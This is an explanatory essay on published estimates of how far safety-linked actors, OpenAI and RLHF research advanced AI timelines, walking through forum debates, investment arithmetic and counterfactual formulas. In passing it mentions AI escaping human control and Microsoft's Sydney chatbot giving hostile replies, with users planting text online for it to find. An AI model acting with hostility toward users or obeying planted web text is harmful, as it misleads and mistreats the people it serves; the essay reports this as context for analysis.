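# Published estimates of how far safety-linked actors advanced AI timelines

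## What does it mean to say that someone brought advanced AI forward?

Published estimates of how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of people who worried about it range from under a week to more than a decade. The low estimate is for the extra investment that ChatGPT drew in a single year, and the high estimate is for the whole movement concerned with the dangers of AI.

People in that movement fear that AI systems more capable than humans could escape human control and possibly cause human extinction. AI safety is the work of preventing this, and alignment is the part of it that tries to make an AI's goals match what people want. A community formed around the problem in the 2000s. Much of it met on the discussion forum LessWrong, and it overlaps with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. Some of the community's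 members and donors then helped to start or fund companies that build advanced AI. Alignment research takes time, so anyone who shortens the timeline (the time left until AI of a given power arrives) probably also leaves less time to make that AI safe.

In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023), Oliver Habryka wrote that his own community and its ideas had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of the three leading labs, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that "we had a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". A counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the people in question. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, was about to close an office in Berkeley that it had run for people working on risks from AI. *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution,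 reprinted the passage, congratulated the movements on their influence, and called those who warn of doom the greatest accelerationists in practice. Habryka gave no number for the effect, but other people did, mostly in forum comments and often in a sentence or two.

### The labs and the funder

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and won a $10,000 prize for it from the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This was the research group of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on the dangers of advanced AI. According to *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025), Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped to connect the company with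 Thiel, a technology investor. Business Insider reports that Thiel invested about $2.25 million after Hassabis caught his interest at a party with a remark about chess. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who later co-founded two institutes concerned with existential risk, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 and started work a few weeks later. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Sam Altman recalls that it started with 15 people trying to work out how to make progress. Hagey traces OpenAI's origins in part to the same circle of Thiel, Altman and Yudkowsky. In 2017, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a couple whose fortune comes from Facebook, gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million through their foundation, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, which also describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as founded in part on effective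 altruist principles.

Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism. Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told an audience in 2025 that he and fellow founder Dario Amodei first bonded as doctoral students over which charitable causes do the most good, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* adds that Amodei has publicly pledged at least a tenth of his income to effective charities, and that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Amodei and his sister Daniela, also a founder, have since distanced themselves from the movement. Daniela's husband,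 Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy, which funds much of AI safety.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. GiveWell (2017) dates its independence to June of that year. It already had an AI programme by then, and Dewey (2017) spoke as the officer in charge of it in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Staff also move from the funder to the labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced such a move after nearly seven years, much of that time spent studying how soon powerful AI might come and how bad it might be.

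None of these ties settles whether a lab would have existed without the community. A reader of Habryka's post accepted his claim for Anthropic and doubted it for the other two: that important people talked at the movement's events is a long way from OpenAI owing its existence to them. The objection seems right to me to press hardest on OpenAI

, where the known ties are conversations and a gift that came a year or more after work had begun.

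### A difference between two dates

A speed-up is how much earlier AI of a specified capability arrives because of some actor. If it arrives in 2032 but would have arrived in 2034 without the actor, the speed-up is two years. A negative speed-up means the actor caused a delay. Nobody can observe the world without the actor, so every estimate depends on an imagined version of that world, which involves four decisions that estimators often leave unstated.

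Anyone estimating a speed-up has to decide what to remove from history. It may be a single release, such as ChatGPT, or a research method, a company, a funder or the entire AI safety movement. Removing something large also removes what it caused. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's blog, tells a story in which warnings about AI led other people to build it. If DeepMind's existence provoked the founding of OpenAI, then a world without DeepMind has no OpenAI either, and DeepMind's speed-up includes OpenAI's. The speed-ups of separate labs therefore can't simply be added up, because some could be counted twice.

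The answer also depends on what the actor's people and money would do instead. In 2020 a LessWrong user asked whether OpenAI was increasing the existential risk from AI, a question that friends had raised after the lab released GPT-3, its large text-generating model. The user later reworded the question to assume OpenAI's good intentions and ask only about the consequences of its work. One respondent objected that "increasing" needs a baseline and, using MIRI as an example, listed several: everyone there might vanish, the organisation might collapse and its staff find other jobs, another body might absorb it, or the same staff might stay on with an empty mission. The baseline could also be a little more or a little less money, but the effects of the two might not be symmetrical, since losing any current employee could do harm while no available recruit would do good. The user then proposed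 comparing OpenAI's effect against a world without OpenAI but with its researchers.

A made-up case shows how much hangs on this. Take a lab that supplies a tenth of all progress towards a goal five years off. If its researchers vanish, the field runs at 90 per cent of its speed and needs almost 5.6 years, so the lab's speed-up is nearly seven months. If they move elsewhere and get four-fifths as much done, the field runs at 98 per cent and arrives about five weeks late. In general, with T the years to the goal, s the lab's share of progress and r the fraction of its work that would have happened anyway:

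speed-up = T × s(1 − r) / (1 − s(1 − r))

When r is 1, the speed-up is zero, however large the lab. It can even be negative, because a researcher who gets no computing power at one lab may get more at another, a possibility also mentioned in the answer about baselines. According to a different reply to the 2020 question, however, OpenAI was trying to reach its goal as fast as possible by a route that DeepMind and other competitors were not taking. Researchers spread among those competitors might never have tried that route, which would make r low.

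The effect of an investment also depends on when it was made. Tuna says that she and Moskovitz backed the labs before it was obvious that the labs would make money, when few other investors may have been ready to invest in their place. By the time Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, one safety-minded investor's refusal to invest would have changed very little.

An estimate also needs an endpoint. This can be a product (such as the first popular chatbot), a capability (such as the first model to write working software) or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do practically any intellectual task a human can. Most of the estimates concern AGI, usually without defining it more closely. A lab may bring a product forward by a year but AGI by much less.

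The last decision is whether to report a median, an expected value or a range, because the same beliefs can give a different answer in each form. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a lab brought AGI forward by one month and a 10% chance that it did so by five years. Their median estimate is one month, but their expected value (the average weighted by probability) is about seven months. Asked for a range, they might say "a month to five years".

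This problem arises in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the LessWrong post by Paul Christiano (2023) where the figure of under a week appeared. One participant saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. Such a belief can change the expected value a good deal while barely changing the median.

### Why a delay can shrink on the way to AGI

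Suppose that without a certain lab, the first popular chatbot would have come out twelve months later and AGI three months later. The pass-through is the share of the chatbot delay that carries over to AGI, in this case a quarter. It is often below one because much of the work toward AGI, such as chip improvements and other groups' research, continues without the chatbot. It could also exceed one if an early product attracts money and researchers whose effects compound. Reporting an estimated chatbot delay as the AGI delay assumes a pass-through of exactly one.

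Hardware overhang is one reason to expect an early start on AGI to bring it forward by less than the head start. The term refers to computing power that builds up unused while AI research is slow, and that lets progress jump once research picks up. If serious work on AGI had started five years later than it did, and the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, the late starters would have had four times as much computing power for the same money. If that let them do in seven years what would otherwise have taken ten, AGI would arrive only two years later.

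A reply to Habryka's post made this case with graphics cards. Demand for video games would have funded better graphics chips whether or not anybody was pursuing AGI, and as those chips became cheaper, someone would eventually have persuaded investors to try large models. The same commenter conceded that extra hardware saves little time if progress depends on ideas that have to come one after another. A late start also has a drawback, because progress is faster during the catch-up and people have less time to react.

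Christiano makes a similar argument about a training method, saying that avoiding it would at best create "an important overhang". A commenter replied that the delay would still be worth having if people then agreed not to rush ahead. This assumes a different counterfactual, in which progress stays slow instead of catching up after a pause.

### RLHF and the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

That training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model such as GPT-3 first learns to predict how a text continues. It picks up a great deal of knowledge that way, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In the usual form of RLHF, people compare several of the model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The developers then gradually adjust the language model towards outputs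 that the reward model scores highly.

OpenAI counts an early 2017 result in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) among its foundational work and describes it as a rudimentary path to aligning AI with human values. Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 to help with alignment, and his post defends that decision. RLHF also makes models more pleasant to use and therefore easier to sell, which is why this safety research comes up in arguments about the speed of AI progress.

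GPT-3 came out in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, with other versions in between. Commenters on Christiano's post laid out their order, citing OpenAI's index of its models. An earlier version, text-davinci-002, was trained to imitate written demonstrations or outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained against a reward model and came out only days before ChatGPT. Some people use "RLHF" only for training against a reward model, while others use it for any training on human ratings, so the date when RLHF entered OpenAI's products depends on the definition.

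ChatGPT also offered a free and convenient chat window, and the underlying models had become much stronger since GPT-3. People who agree on how much investment ChatGPT attracted can therefore still disagree about how much of that investment to credit to RLHF.

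## How far did RLHF and ChatGPT move the date?

Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. One of his critics estimated the effect of ChatGPT at 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of that to RLHF. The two debated the question in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January and February 2023. They showed part of their arithmetic, which few others who have published estimates have done.

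Christiano argued that RLHF had little effect on anyone's revenue at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and developers could patch many of the remaining faults with cruder tricks. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought that by then other people would have had strong reasons to develop it. He also expected safety researchers to have little effect on the pace of AI progress in general, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and because each extra person in a crowded field adds less than the one before. He allowed that the details of a particular case could outweigh this general argument.

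A commenter, probably Oliver Habryka, replied that ChatGPT was such a case (a footnote Christiano added later mentions "Oliver's comments below"). The commenter saw RLHF as roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which together amounted to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The commenter also recalled arguing for two years with people who worked on RLHF. They had doubted that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, because if it did, commercially motivated researchers would already be working on it.

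Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable. Investment in AI also depended on Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI and the success of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), among other things, and crediting every cause so generously would produce a total many times the actual investment. Another commenter pointed out that such totals can be legitimate. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each is responsible for all of it, and their effects add up to two companies. Christiano's second objection seems stronger. He argued that ChatGPT was a sensation because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that people would have noticed before long anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it more sensible to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how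 long.

### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Christiano asked how much the world would invest in AI in 2023. The critic guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, about $100 billion of it in new companies and the rest inside firms like Google and Microsoft. The critic then assumed that the total varies by about 50% between years and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depends on how well AI products do. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount, which the critic thought was about right for the most successful AI product so far.

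Christiano made a point in his critic's favor. When many independent causes push a total up or down, they partly cancel, so the squares of their effects add up rather than the effects themselves. A hundred causes worth $10 billion each would typically move the total by only $100 billion. The total could therefore reflect quite a few effects as large as the one the critic claimed.

A third participant thought the investment total was badly inflated. At $50 billion a year, each of four large technology companies could pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, when their entire workforces numbered 100,000 to 200,000. This commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. The correction matters less than it seems to, because if the critic's proportions are right, ChatGPT accounts for 8% to 20% of a quarter of all AI investment, or 2% to 5% of the total, whatever its size.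 A smaller total makes the proportional rise bigger only if the $10 billion figure has independent support, and the main support offered was a comparison with other products that have as many users.

Once he saw how broadly the critic was defining AI investment, Christiano accepted a rise of 2% to 5%. He guessed that this could bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, depending on how fast investment was already growing, how quickly returns diminish and how much progress depends on skilled people. If the rise lasted only a year, the effect would be under a week. He expected a delay of one to four weeks if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT, but added that he hadn't thought about it much.

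The critic's own figure, also an expected value, was 8 to 16 weeks. The critic expected much of the new money to go directly towards AGI, so multiplied its effect by three to five, but was very uncertain about the multiplier. This would raise Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks to 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of the difference came from the small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. When Reuters reported on 1 February that ChatGPT had the fastest-growing user base on record, the critic raised the estimate of its impact by half, which would turn 8 to 16 weeks into 12 to 24.

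| Estimator | Missing from the imagined world | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A lasting 2–5% rise in AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The same rise for a single year | Under 1 week |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| The critic | ChatGPT, including its effect on the race | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano, in the later footnote | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |

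### A formula for the conversion

Christiano didn't explain how he turned percentages into weeks. The following model is only an illustration of how one might do it. Suppose that investment in AI grows by a factor G each year, and that AGI arrives when yearly investment reaches a certain level. If something raises investment by a fraction x and the rise lasts, investment reaches every later level a little sooner. The speed-up is the time that ordinary growth would have needed to produce the same rise:

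speed-up in years = ln(1 + x) / ln(G)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a 5% rise and investment growing by half each year, the speed-up is 0.049 / 0.405 = 0.12 years, or about six weeks. The last two rows of the table below apply the critic's multiplier, with the low end of the rise multiplied by three and the high end by five.

| Lasting rise (x) | Investment grows 1.5-fold a year | Investment grows 5-fold a year |
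|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| 5% | 6.3 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| 6% (2% × 3) | 7.5 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| 25% (5% × 5) | 6.6 months | 7.2 weeks |

When investment is growing fast, extra money produces only a small speed-up, because the field would soon have had that money anyway. The formula gives Christiano's one to two weeks if investment grows about threefold a year. Investment of $200 billion can't keep growing that fast for long, since it would pass $16 trillion in four years. Christiano presumably lowered his estimate to account for the other limits he mentioned, such as the supply of skilled people. The critic's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks fits growth of 1.5-fold to 2-fold a year, even without the race effects.

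The formula assumes that only money limits progress towards AGI, that each dollar speeds progress equally wherever it is spent (the multiplier is a rough correction for this), and that investment stays higher by the same proportion until AGI arrives. The last assumption greatly affects the result. If the $10 billion was instead a one-off, and AGI requires a fixed total of spending that the world would reach in five years, with annual spending growing by half each year, the world would by then be spending $1.5 trillion to $3.8 trillion a year. An extra $10 billion would save between one day and two and a half days, which agrees with Christiano's "under a week". The two sides could therefore have settled more of their disagreement by asking how long ChatGPT's effect on investment would last than by arguing about its size in 2023.

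### Would supervised training have done as well?

These weeks are an estimate for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts only for the part that OpenAI could not have achieved without it. Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had nearly the same impact. The critic said their disagreement probably hinged on this point, arguing that RLHF lets developers train for a wider range of goals and that writing enough good examples by hand would have been much more laborious. This was especially true of examples that teach a chatbot to avoid controversial remarks, which the critic considered the main problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that OpenAI had almost certainly written such examples too, and that the main problem with earlier chatbots was their far weaker underlying models.

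The closest thing to a test is comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, the models from before and after OpenAI began training its public models against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side results that showed a real but modest improvement. A commenter who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year said the big improvement came earlier, between the original GPT-3 and 002, and that the gain from 002 to 003 was much less clear. Someone else had run small Turing tests on 002 and found its conversation unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

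Neither leap shows the effect of the training method alone. According to another participant in the thread, 002 and 003 share a newer base model than the original GPT-3, so the first leap combines a stronger base model with better training. OpenAI may also have changed the data between 002 and 003. And under the broader definition of RLHF, 002 had some too, so a modest gap between 002 and 003 doesn't show how much the two kinds of RLHF achieved together.

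Average quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. One commenter warned that scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave, which is what a large company fears. Another guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and much more to prevent bad ones. If so, RLHF could determine whether a company is willing to release a chatbot at all. A third objected that this depends on the use, because someone who picks the best of five answers doesn't much care how bad the worst one is.

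In February 2023 the critic cited Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, as new evidence. Sydney was becoming notorious for hostile replies, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. The critic concluded that the next best method after RLHF had produced a commercially useless product, and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. The critic also offered to bet that further supervised training alone would leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

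This evidence is weak because it rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained the system, and there are other explanations for what went wrong. Sydney could search the web, and some users planted text online for it to find. One participant thought Microsoft had done the training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that 002 and an early version of LaMDA, Google's conversational model, did not, even though those two were trained without RLHF in the narrow sense. The critic accepted that poor data might be to blame but doubted it.

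Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, is some evidence that a chatbot could impress people without RLHF. One commenter said that people seemed impressed with it and that it seemed to rely mostly on prompts and training on role-play dialogue. But nobody in the thread could say how the company had trained its models, and the same commenter acknowledged that it might have used RLHF too.

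Overall, the testimony supports Christiano on the quality of the answers and gives the critic a fair case on reliability, but it doesn't support a particular percentage. The free chat window needed no RLHF, and a commenter who had followed the models closely credited the window with most of the excitement, because models nearly as good had been available to developers since at least March 2022 without attracting much attention. If RLHF nevertheless deserves half the credit, as the critic maintained, its share of the 8 to 16 weeks is 4 to 8 weeks.

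### Would someone else have done it?

Even if nothing could replace RLHF, another team might have developed it a little later. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Metacast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* also credits Schulman with leading its creation. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so in Christiano's view he would obviously have done this or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would help to sell AI. Christiano doubted this, saying that Schulman wanted to make useful things.

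The critic asked for examples at labs with no connection to Christiano, and claimed that none of those labs that focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. There was at least one candidate, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists alongside ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as an application of the method. But Sparrow may not be independent either, because Geoffrey Irving, who started the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models, had since moved to DeepMind.

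The dates somewhat support the critic. Irving's team finished its first project in 2019, and a follow-up paper brought the method to a state that Christiano considered ready for products. ChatGPT appeared about two and a half years after GPT-3 (the critic remembered the gap as a year and a half). If RLHF was such an obvious step, competitors had plenty of time to take it. Christiano answered that RLHF had little commercial value until the models were good enough, and that other people would have implemented it once it became valuable.

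The AI safety company Conjecture argued against this reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (15 February 2023). It argued that few researchers work at the frontier and that the market put little pressure on them before ChatGPT, so an idea that looks obvious to one person can go unused for years. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to reason in steps. A small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for some years before it spread, after which labs began training models to reason this way. Conjecture also argued that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration on the grounds that someone else would have caused it anyway, the accelerations would soon add up.

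The chain-of-thought example counts against assuming that the delay without RLHF would have been short. Another of Conjecture's arguments is less convincing as it stands. It drew AI progress as an exponential curve and claimed that a slight early push leads to catastrophe significantly earlier. On such a curve, a one-off rise of 5% produces an ever larger gap in capability, but it brings every later milestone forward by the same few weeks. The formula above doesn't include the time left until AGI.

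The gain in time increases only if the push changes the rate of growth. If ChatGPT permanently raised the growth of AI investment from 50% to 60% a year, a tenfold increase would take 4.9 years instead of 5.7, and if AGI needed that increase, it would come more than nine months sooner. A lasting race between Google and Microsoft could have had such an effect. The critic's worry about the race is therefore a claim about the growth rate, and neither side estimated the race's effect on it.

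Another commenter argued that Christiano's work had either achieved nothing, if others would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up dangerous technology, if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that in most of science people mainly make things happen sooner, and that this matters a great deal. He had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could start on the harder methods that build on it. But his defence is limited because developing RLHF earlier gave companies, as well as safety researchers, more time with it.

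It is also doubtful how much the researchers gained from their head start. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with models as capable as GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to start working with models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. He said the most compelling argument against the value of his work was that he could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF.

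### What Christiano said later

Long after the original exchange, Christiano added the footnote with his estimate of a few days. He guessed "wildly" that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top ten, and that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. That fits his estimate of a few days, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He accepted that this was a large effect for one person. But he did not think it was a major harm to bring forward by a week a public awakening like the one ChatGPT caused, partly because so little work to reduce the risks was being done each week in 2018.

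He returned to the subject later in 2023 on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, when Dwarkesh Patel suggested that ChatGPT had drawn billions into AI. Christiano said slower AI development would be good on balance. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, but much less harm than a general acceleration of AI, because it had also prompted governments and the public to start preparing. Without it, the shock might have come with GPT-4 or a later model, leaving less time to prepare before AI became dangerous.

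In the same interview, Christiano guessed that if AI development slowed by a year at that point, half to two-thirds of the year would be "clawed back" later, as researchers caught up on the easy improvements they had missed. A third to a half of the delay would remain when AGI arrived. On that basis, the critic's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would fall to about 3 to 8. Christiano's own estimate of one to four weeks may already include this discount, because he had made the same argument about catching up in his original post.

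He also told Patel that RLHF had been "mostly a case of acceleration", since he was fairly sure someone would eventually have developed it. But he now described alignment as part of what makes AI work as a technology, and said that some degree of it makes AI systems much more usable. This seems to conflict with his earlier claim that RLHF hardly mattered to revenue. The two claims are compatible only if supervised training could have provided most of the same usefulness, and he and his critic never agreed on whether it could.

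## How far did OpenAI move the date?

Christiano and his critic estimated a shift of weeks because they imagined history without one particular product. A LessWrong commenter instead imagined it without OpenAI's decisions to build a much larger language model and to invest in RLHF, and guessed that those decisions had brought AGI 3 to 7 years closer.

The comment appears under *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a post by Andrew Critch, who had by then spent about twelve years working to reduce existential risk, including a period at MIRI. Critch judged OpenAI's influence on that risk to be good on balance. He argued that its products were helpful enough to spread and faulty enough to worry people, which finally let the public discuss AI's dangers in concrete terms. He also thought critics singled out OpenAI because it was more open than other labs and so gave them more to criticize.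 He was still pessimistic about AI, putting humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%.

### Three to seven years

The commenter asked how much later someone else would have built a model with ChatGPT's abilities if OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-2 into GPT-3 or worked on RLHF. The commenter thought few organisations could have made either bet, and even fewer would have made it soon. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. On the commenter's estimate, the first equivalent would otherwise have come out between late 2025 and late 2029, about three to seven years later. The commenter described the range as "just my eyeballing", had little confidence in it and asked readers for a better-informed one.

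The commenter used ChatGPT as the marker because they thought that was when the world noticed what AI could do. Once one company has such a chatbot, building a bigger model is the obvious next step, and the commenter could not imagine another three years passing without something as good as GPT-4. OpenAI took less than four months, so a world without OpenAI might lag further behind at GPT-4 than at ChatGPT. The range of 3 to 7 years does not include that extra lag.

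The argument depends entirely on the claim that hardly anyone else would have tried. That claim has some support, since a respondent to the 2020 LessWrong question had already said that OpenAI was following a route its competitors were not taking. But the commenter did not go through the candidates one by one, and it is hard to tell what Google, the most important of them, would have done. Google probably had the most powerful language model in the world at one point, PaLM, and did not release it as a product. The commenter doubted that such restraint could last, and gave a 50% chance that Google would have a competitor to ChatGPT before 2024 and a 90% chance before 2025. Those odds are little evidence of what Google would have done without OpenAI, because they assume Google was responding to a rival's success. PaLM is little evidence either, because Google built it after GPT-3 had shown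 what scale could do.

The commenter put OpenAI at perhaps the 90th percentile of the labs that might have existed in its place. It had an unusual non-profit structure and a charter that promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. It had also kept GPT-4's technical details private and published its thinking about the risks. The commenter did not think this made up for the loss of 3 to 7 years of alignment work, or of 3 to 7 years of life for everyone if AGI proves fatal. Critch's main point in OpenAI's favour was that its products woke the public up. The commenter gave OpenAI no credit for this, arguing that almost any company with such a technology would have sold it, and that OpenAI had helped to cause the danger it alerted people to.

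### Chips or ideas

So far the estimate concerns a chatbot. To turn it into a claim about AGI, the commenter described two imaginary worlds.

In one of the commenter's scenarios, the date of AGI depends only on the price of computing power. Somebody builds it once chips are cheap enough, in a year the commenter writes as 20XY. Chip prices fall at the same pace whether or not OpenAI releases GPT-3 and GPT-4, so OpenAI does not bring AGI forward at all. It only makes the intermediate models arrive earlier, which gives researchers more time to study them and the public an earlier warning. The commenter called OpenAI's work in such a world strictly good.

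In the other world, the price of chips is irrelevant, and AGI depends on a series of advances that the field makes more or less in order. The commenter's examples were the transformer, RLHF, the Chinchilla scaling laws (a finding about how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text) and the increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If OpenAI makes one of these advances five years early, the later ones and AGI also come five years early. OpenAI's success may also draw more people into the field, which would speed up the later advances and bring AGI forward by more than five years.

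The commenter called both models false, because a clever method can partly make up for a lack of computing power and the other way round, but thought the real world closer to the one that waits for ideas. The comment offers no evidence for that judgement. It matters a great deal, as a simple mixture of the two worlds shows. Suppose AGI requires a fixed number of doublings in effective computing power, and that each year better methods supply a of them and cheaper chips supply h. If the absence of OpenAI leaves the field's methods D years behind for good, then on the day AGI would have arrived the field is still a × D doublings short, and it makes them up at a rate of a + h a year:

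speed-up for AGI = D × a / (a + h)

The pass-through is the share of progress that comes from ideas. If methods double in effectiveness every year and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, the pass-through is about 0.7, so advancing the chatbot by 3 to 7 years advances AGI by 2 to 5 years. If methods improve only as fast as the computing power a dollar buys, AGI is advanced by 1.5 to 3.5 years.

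Both the formula and the commenter's first world leave out how much money people are willing to spend. A lab can get more computing power by waiting for chips to get cheaper or by buying more of them, and the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was largely a decision to buy more. The commenter partly recognised this, attributing progress to new insights and to "trying out old, but expensive, ideas". If OpenAI's success persuaded others to spend more, it brought AGI forward even in a world where only computing power counts.

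Readers of the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) disagreed about how long such an effect could last. One thought it a fantasy that OpenAI could change the timeline much, because chip makers such as Nvidia set the pace in the long run and nobody can keep spending ten times as much on every new generation of models. Another reader, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Akash shared the essay in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, called ChatGPT a compelling proof of concept for pouring money into AI. Both may be right, because a rise in spending that must end some day can still bring AGI forward if AGI arrives before the rise ends.

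### Was Google six months behind?

Another commenter under Critch's post thought that Google and others were probably only about six months from releasing their own chatbots. This guess and the estimate of 3 to 7 years could both be right, because they leave different things out of history. The six-month guess leaves out only the releases of late 2022 and early 2023, so OpenAI has still published GPT-3 and Google has still built its own large models since then. The longer estimate also leaves out GPT-3. Without it, Google could have needed many more years, even if it was only six months behind OpenAI in 2022.

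The evidence in Alexander's essay fits either reading. He wrote that at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within a few months of GPT, and that small companies had produced Stable Diffusion and Midjourney within a few months of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. He concluded that OpenAI had gained no lasting lead and had merely moved everyone forward together. If the rivals were copying OpenAI, he is right, and the speed-up could be large. If they had been working towards the same thing all along, OpenAI beat them by a few months and the speed-up is about that size. Even if OpenAI's advances were easy to copy, as one of Alexander's readers said, they could have gone untried for years without OpenAI, and the speed of the imitators doesn't show how long that would have been.

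OpenAI's critics and defenders also disagreed about its founding. Alexander recalled that in the early 2010s, people who worried about AI wanted above all to avoid a race. They hoped that DeepMind, then the only big AI company, would go slowly and get everything right, and he blamed Elon Musk for ruining this plan by founding OpenAI in 2015. A reader objected that Nvidia, the large technology companies and academia had certainly never agreed to the plan. Christiano called the arrangement relatively flimsy in a 2022 comment. If it would probably have failed anyway, OpenAI is less responsible for the race that followed.

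The commenter who gave the six months agreed that OpenAI had probably shortened timelines. After a month of going back and forth about the company's influence, the commenter still found it reassuring that so many people were now discussing AI risk seriously. The commenter also relayed an objection from a private discussion that some product would have frightened the public sooner or later, perhaps with just as much time left before AGI, so the fright may not count as an effect of OpenAI, whereas the race between companies certainly does. The commenter accepted this reasoning but suggested that without ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 in quick succession, the public might have got used to each small improvement and never become frightened. That is possible, but the benefit would then come from the speed of OpenAI's releases, which is what its critics object to.

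### Did useful preparation start earlier too?

One reply accepted that years had been lost but disputed their value. It argued that before language models, people working on alignment tended to imagine AGI as something like a computer program that pursued its goal completely literally. One of their thought experiments was the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, by any means. If a language model ran the device, it would probably do what the user meant. The reply added that artificial networks had turned out to work more like brains than the older writing assumed, and that researchers could now experiment on them instead of relying on theory alone. If most of the earlier work was a dead end, researchers would have gained little from a few more years without language models.

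The estimate's author restated this argument in terms that the other person accepted as exactly right. On this view, the time that matters runs from when researchers can make real technical progress to the arrival of AGI, a period the author called preparation time. OpenAI may have brought AGI forward, but it also brought forward the start of preparation time, and if the start moved further than the end, the world benefited.

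Whether OpenAI moved the date of AGI depends on how language models and AGI are connected. AGI might have come without language models. Or it might always follow them by a fixed number of years, or the gap might vary, in which case OpenAI could have widened or narrowed it. The author guessed that the gap is roughly fixed, because language models are impressive and practical enough to start the push that leads to AGI. The table shows what follows if OpenAI brought language models forward by five years, the middle of the range.

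| Pass-through | AGI comes earlier by | Preparation time grows by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only chip prices matter) | 0 years | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 (the author's guess of a fixed gap) | 5 years | 0 years |

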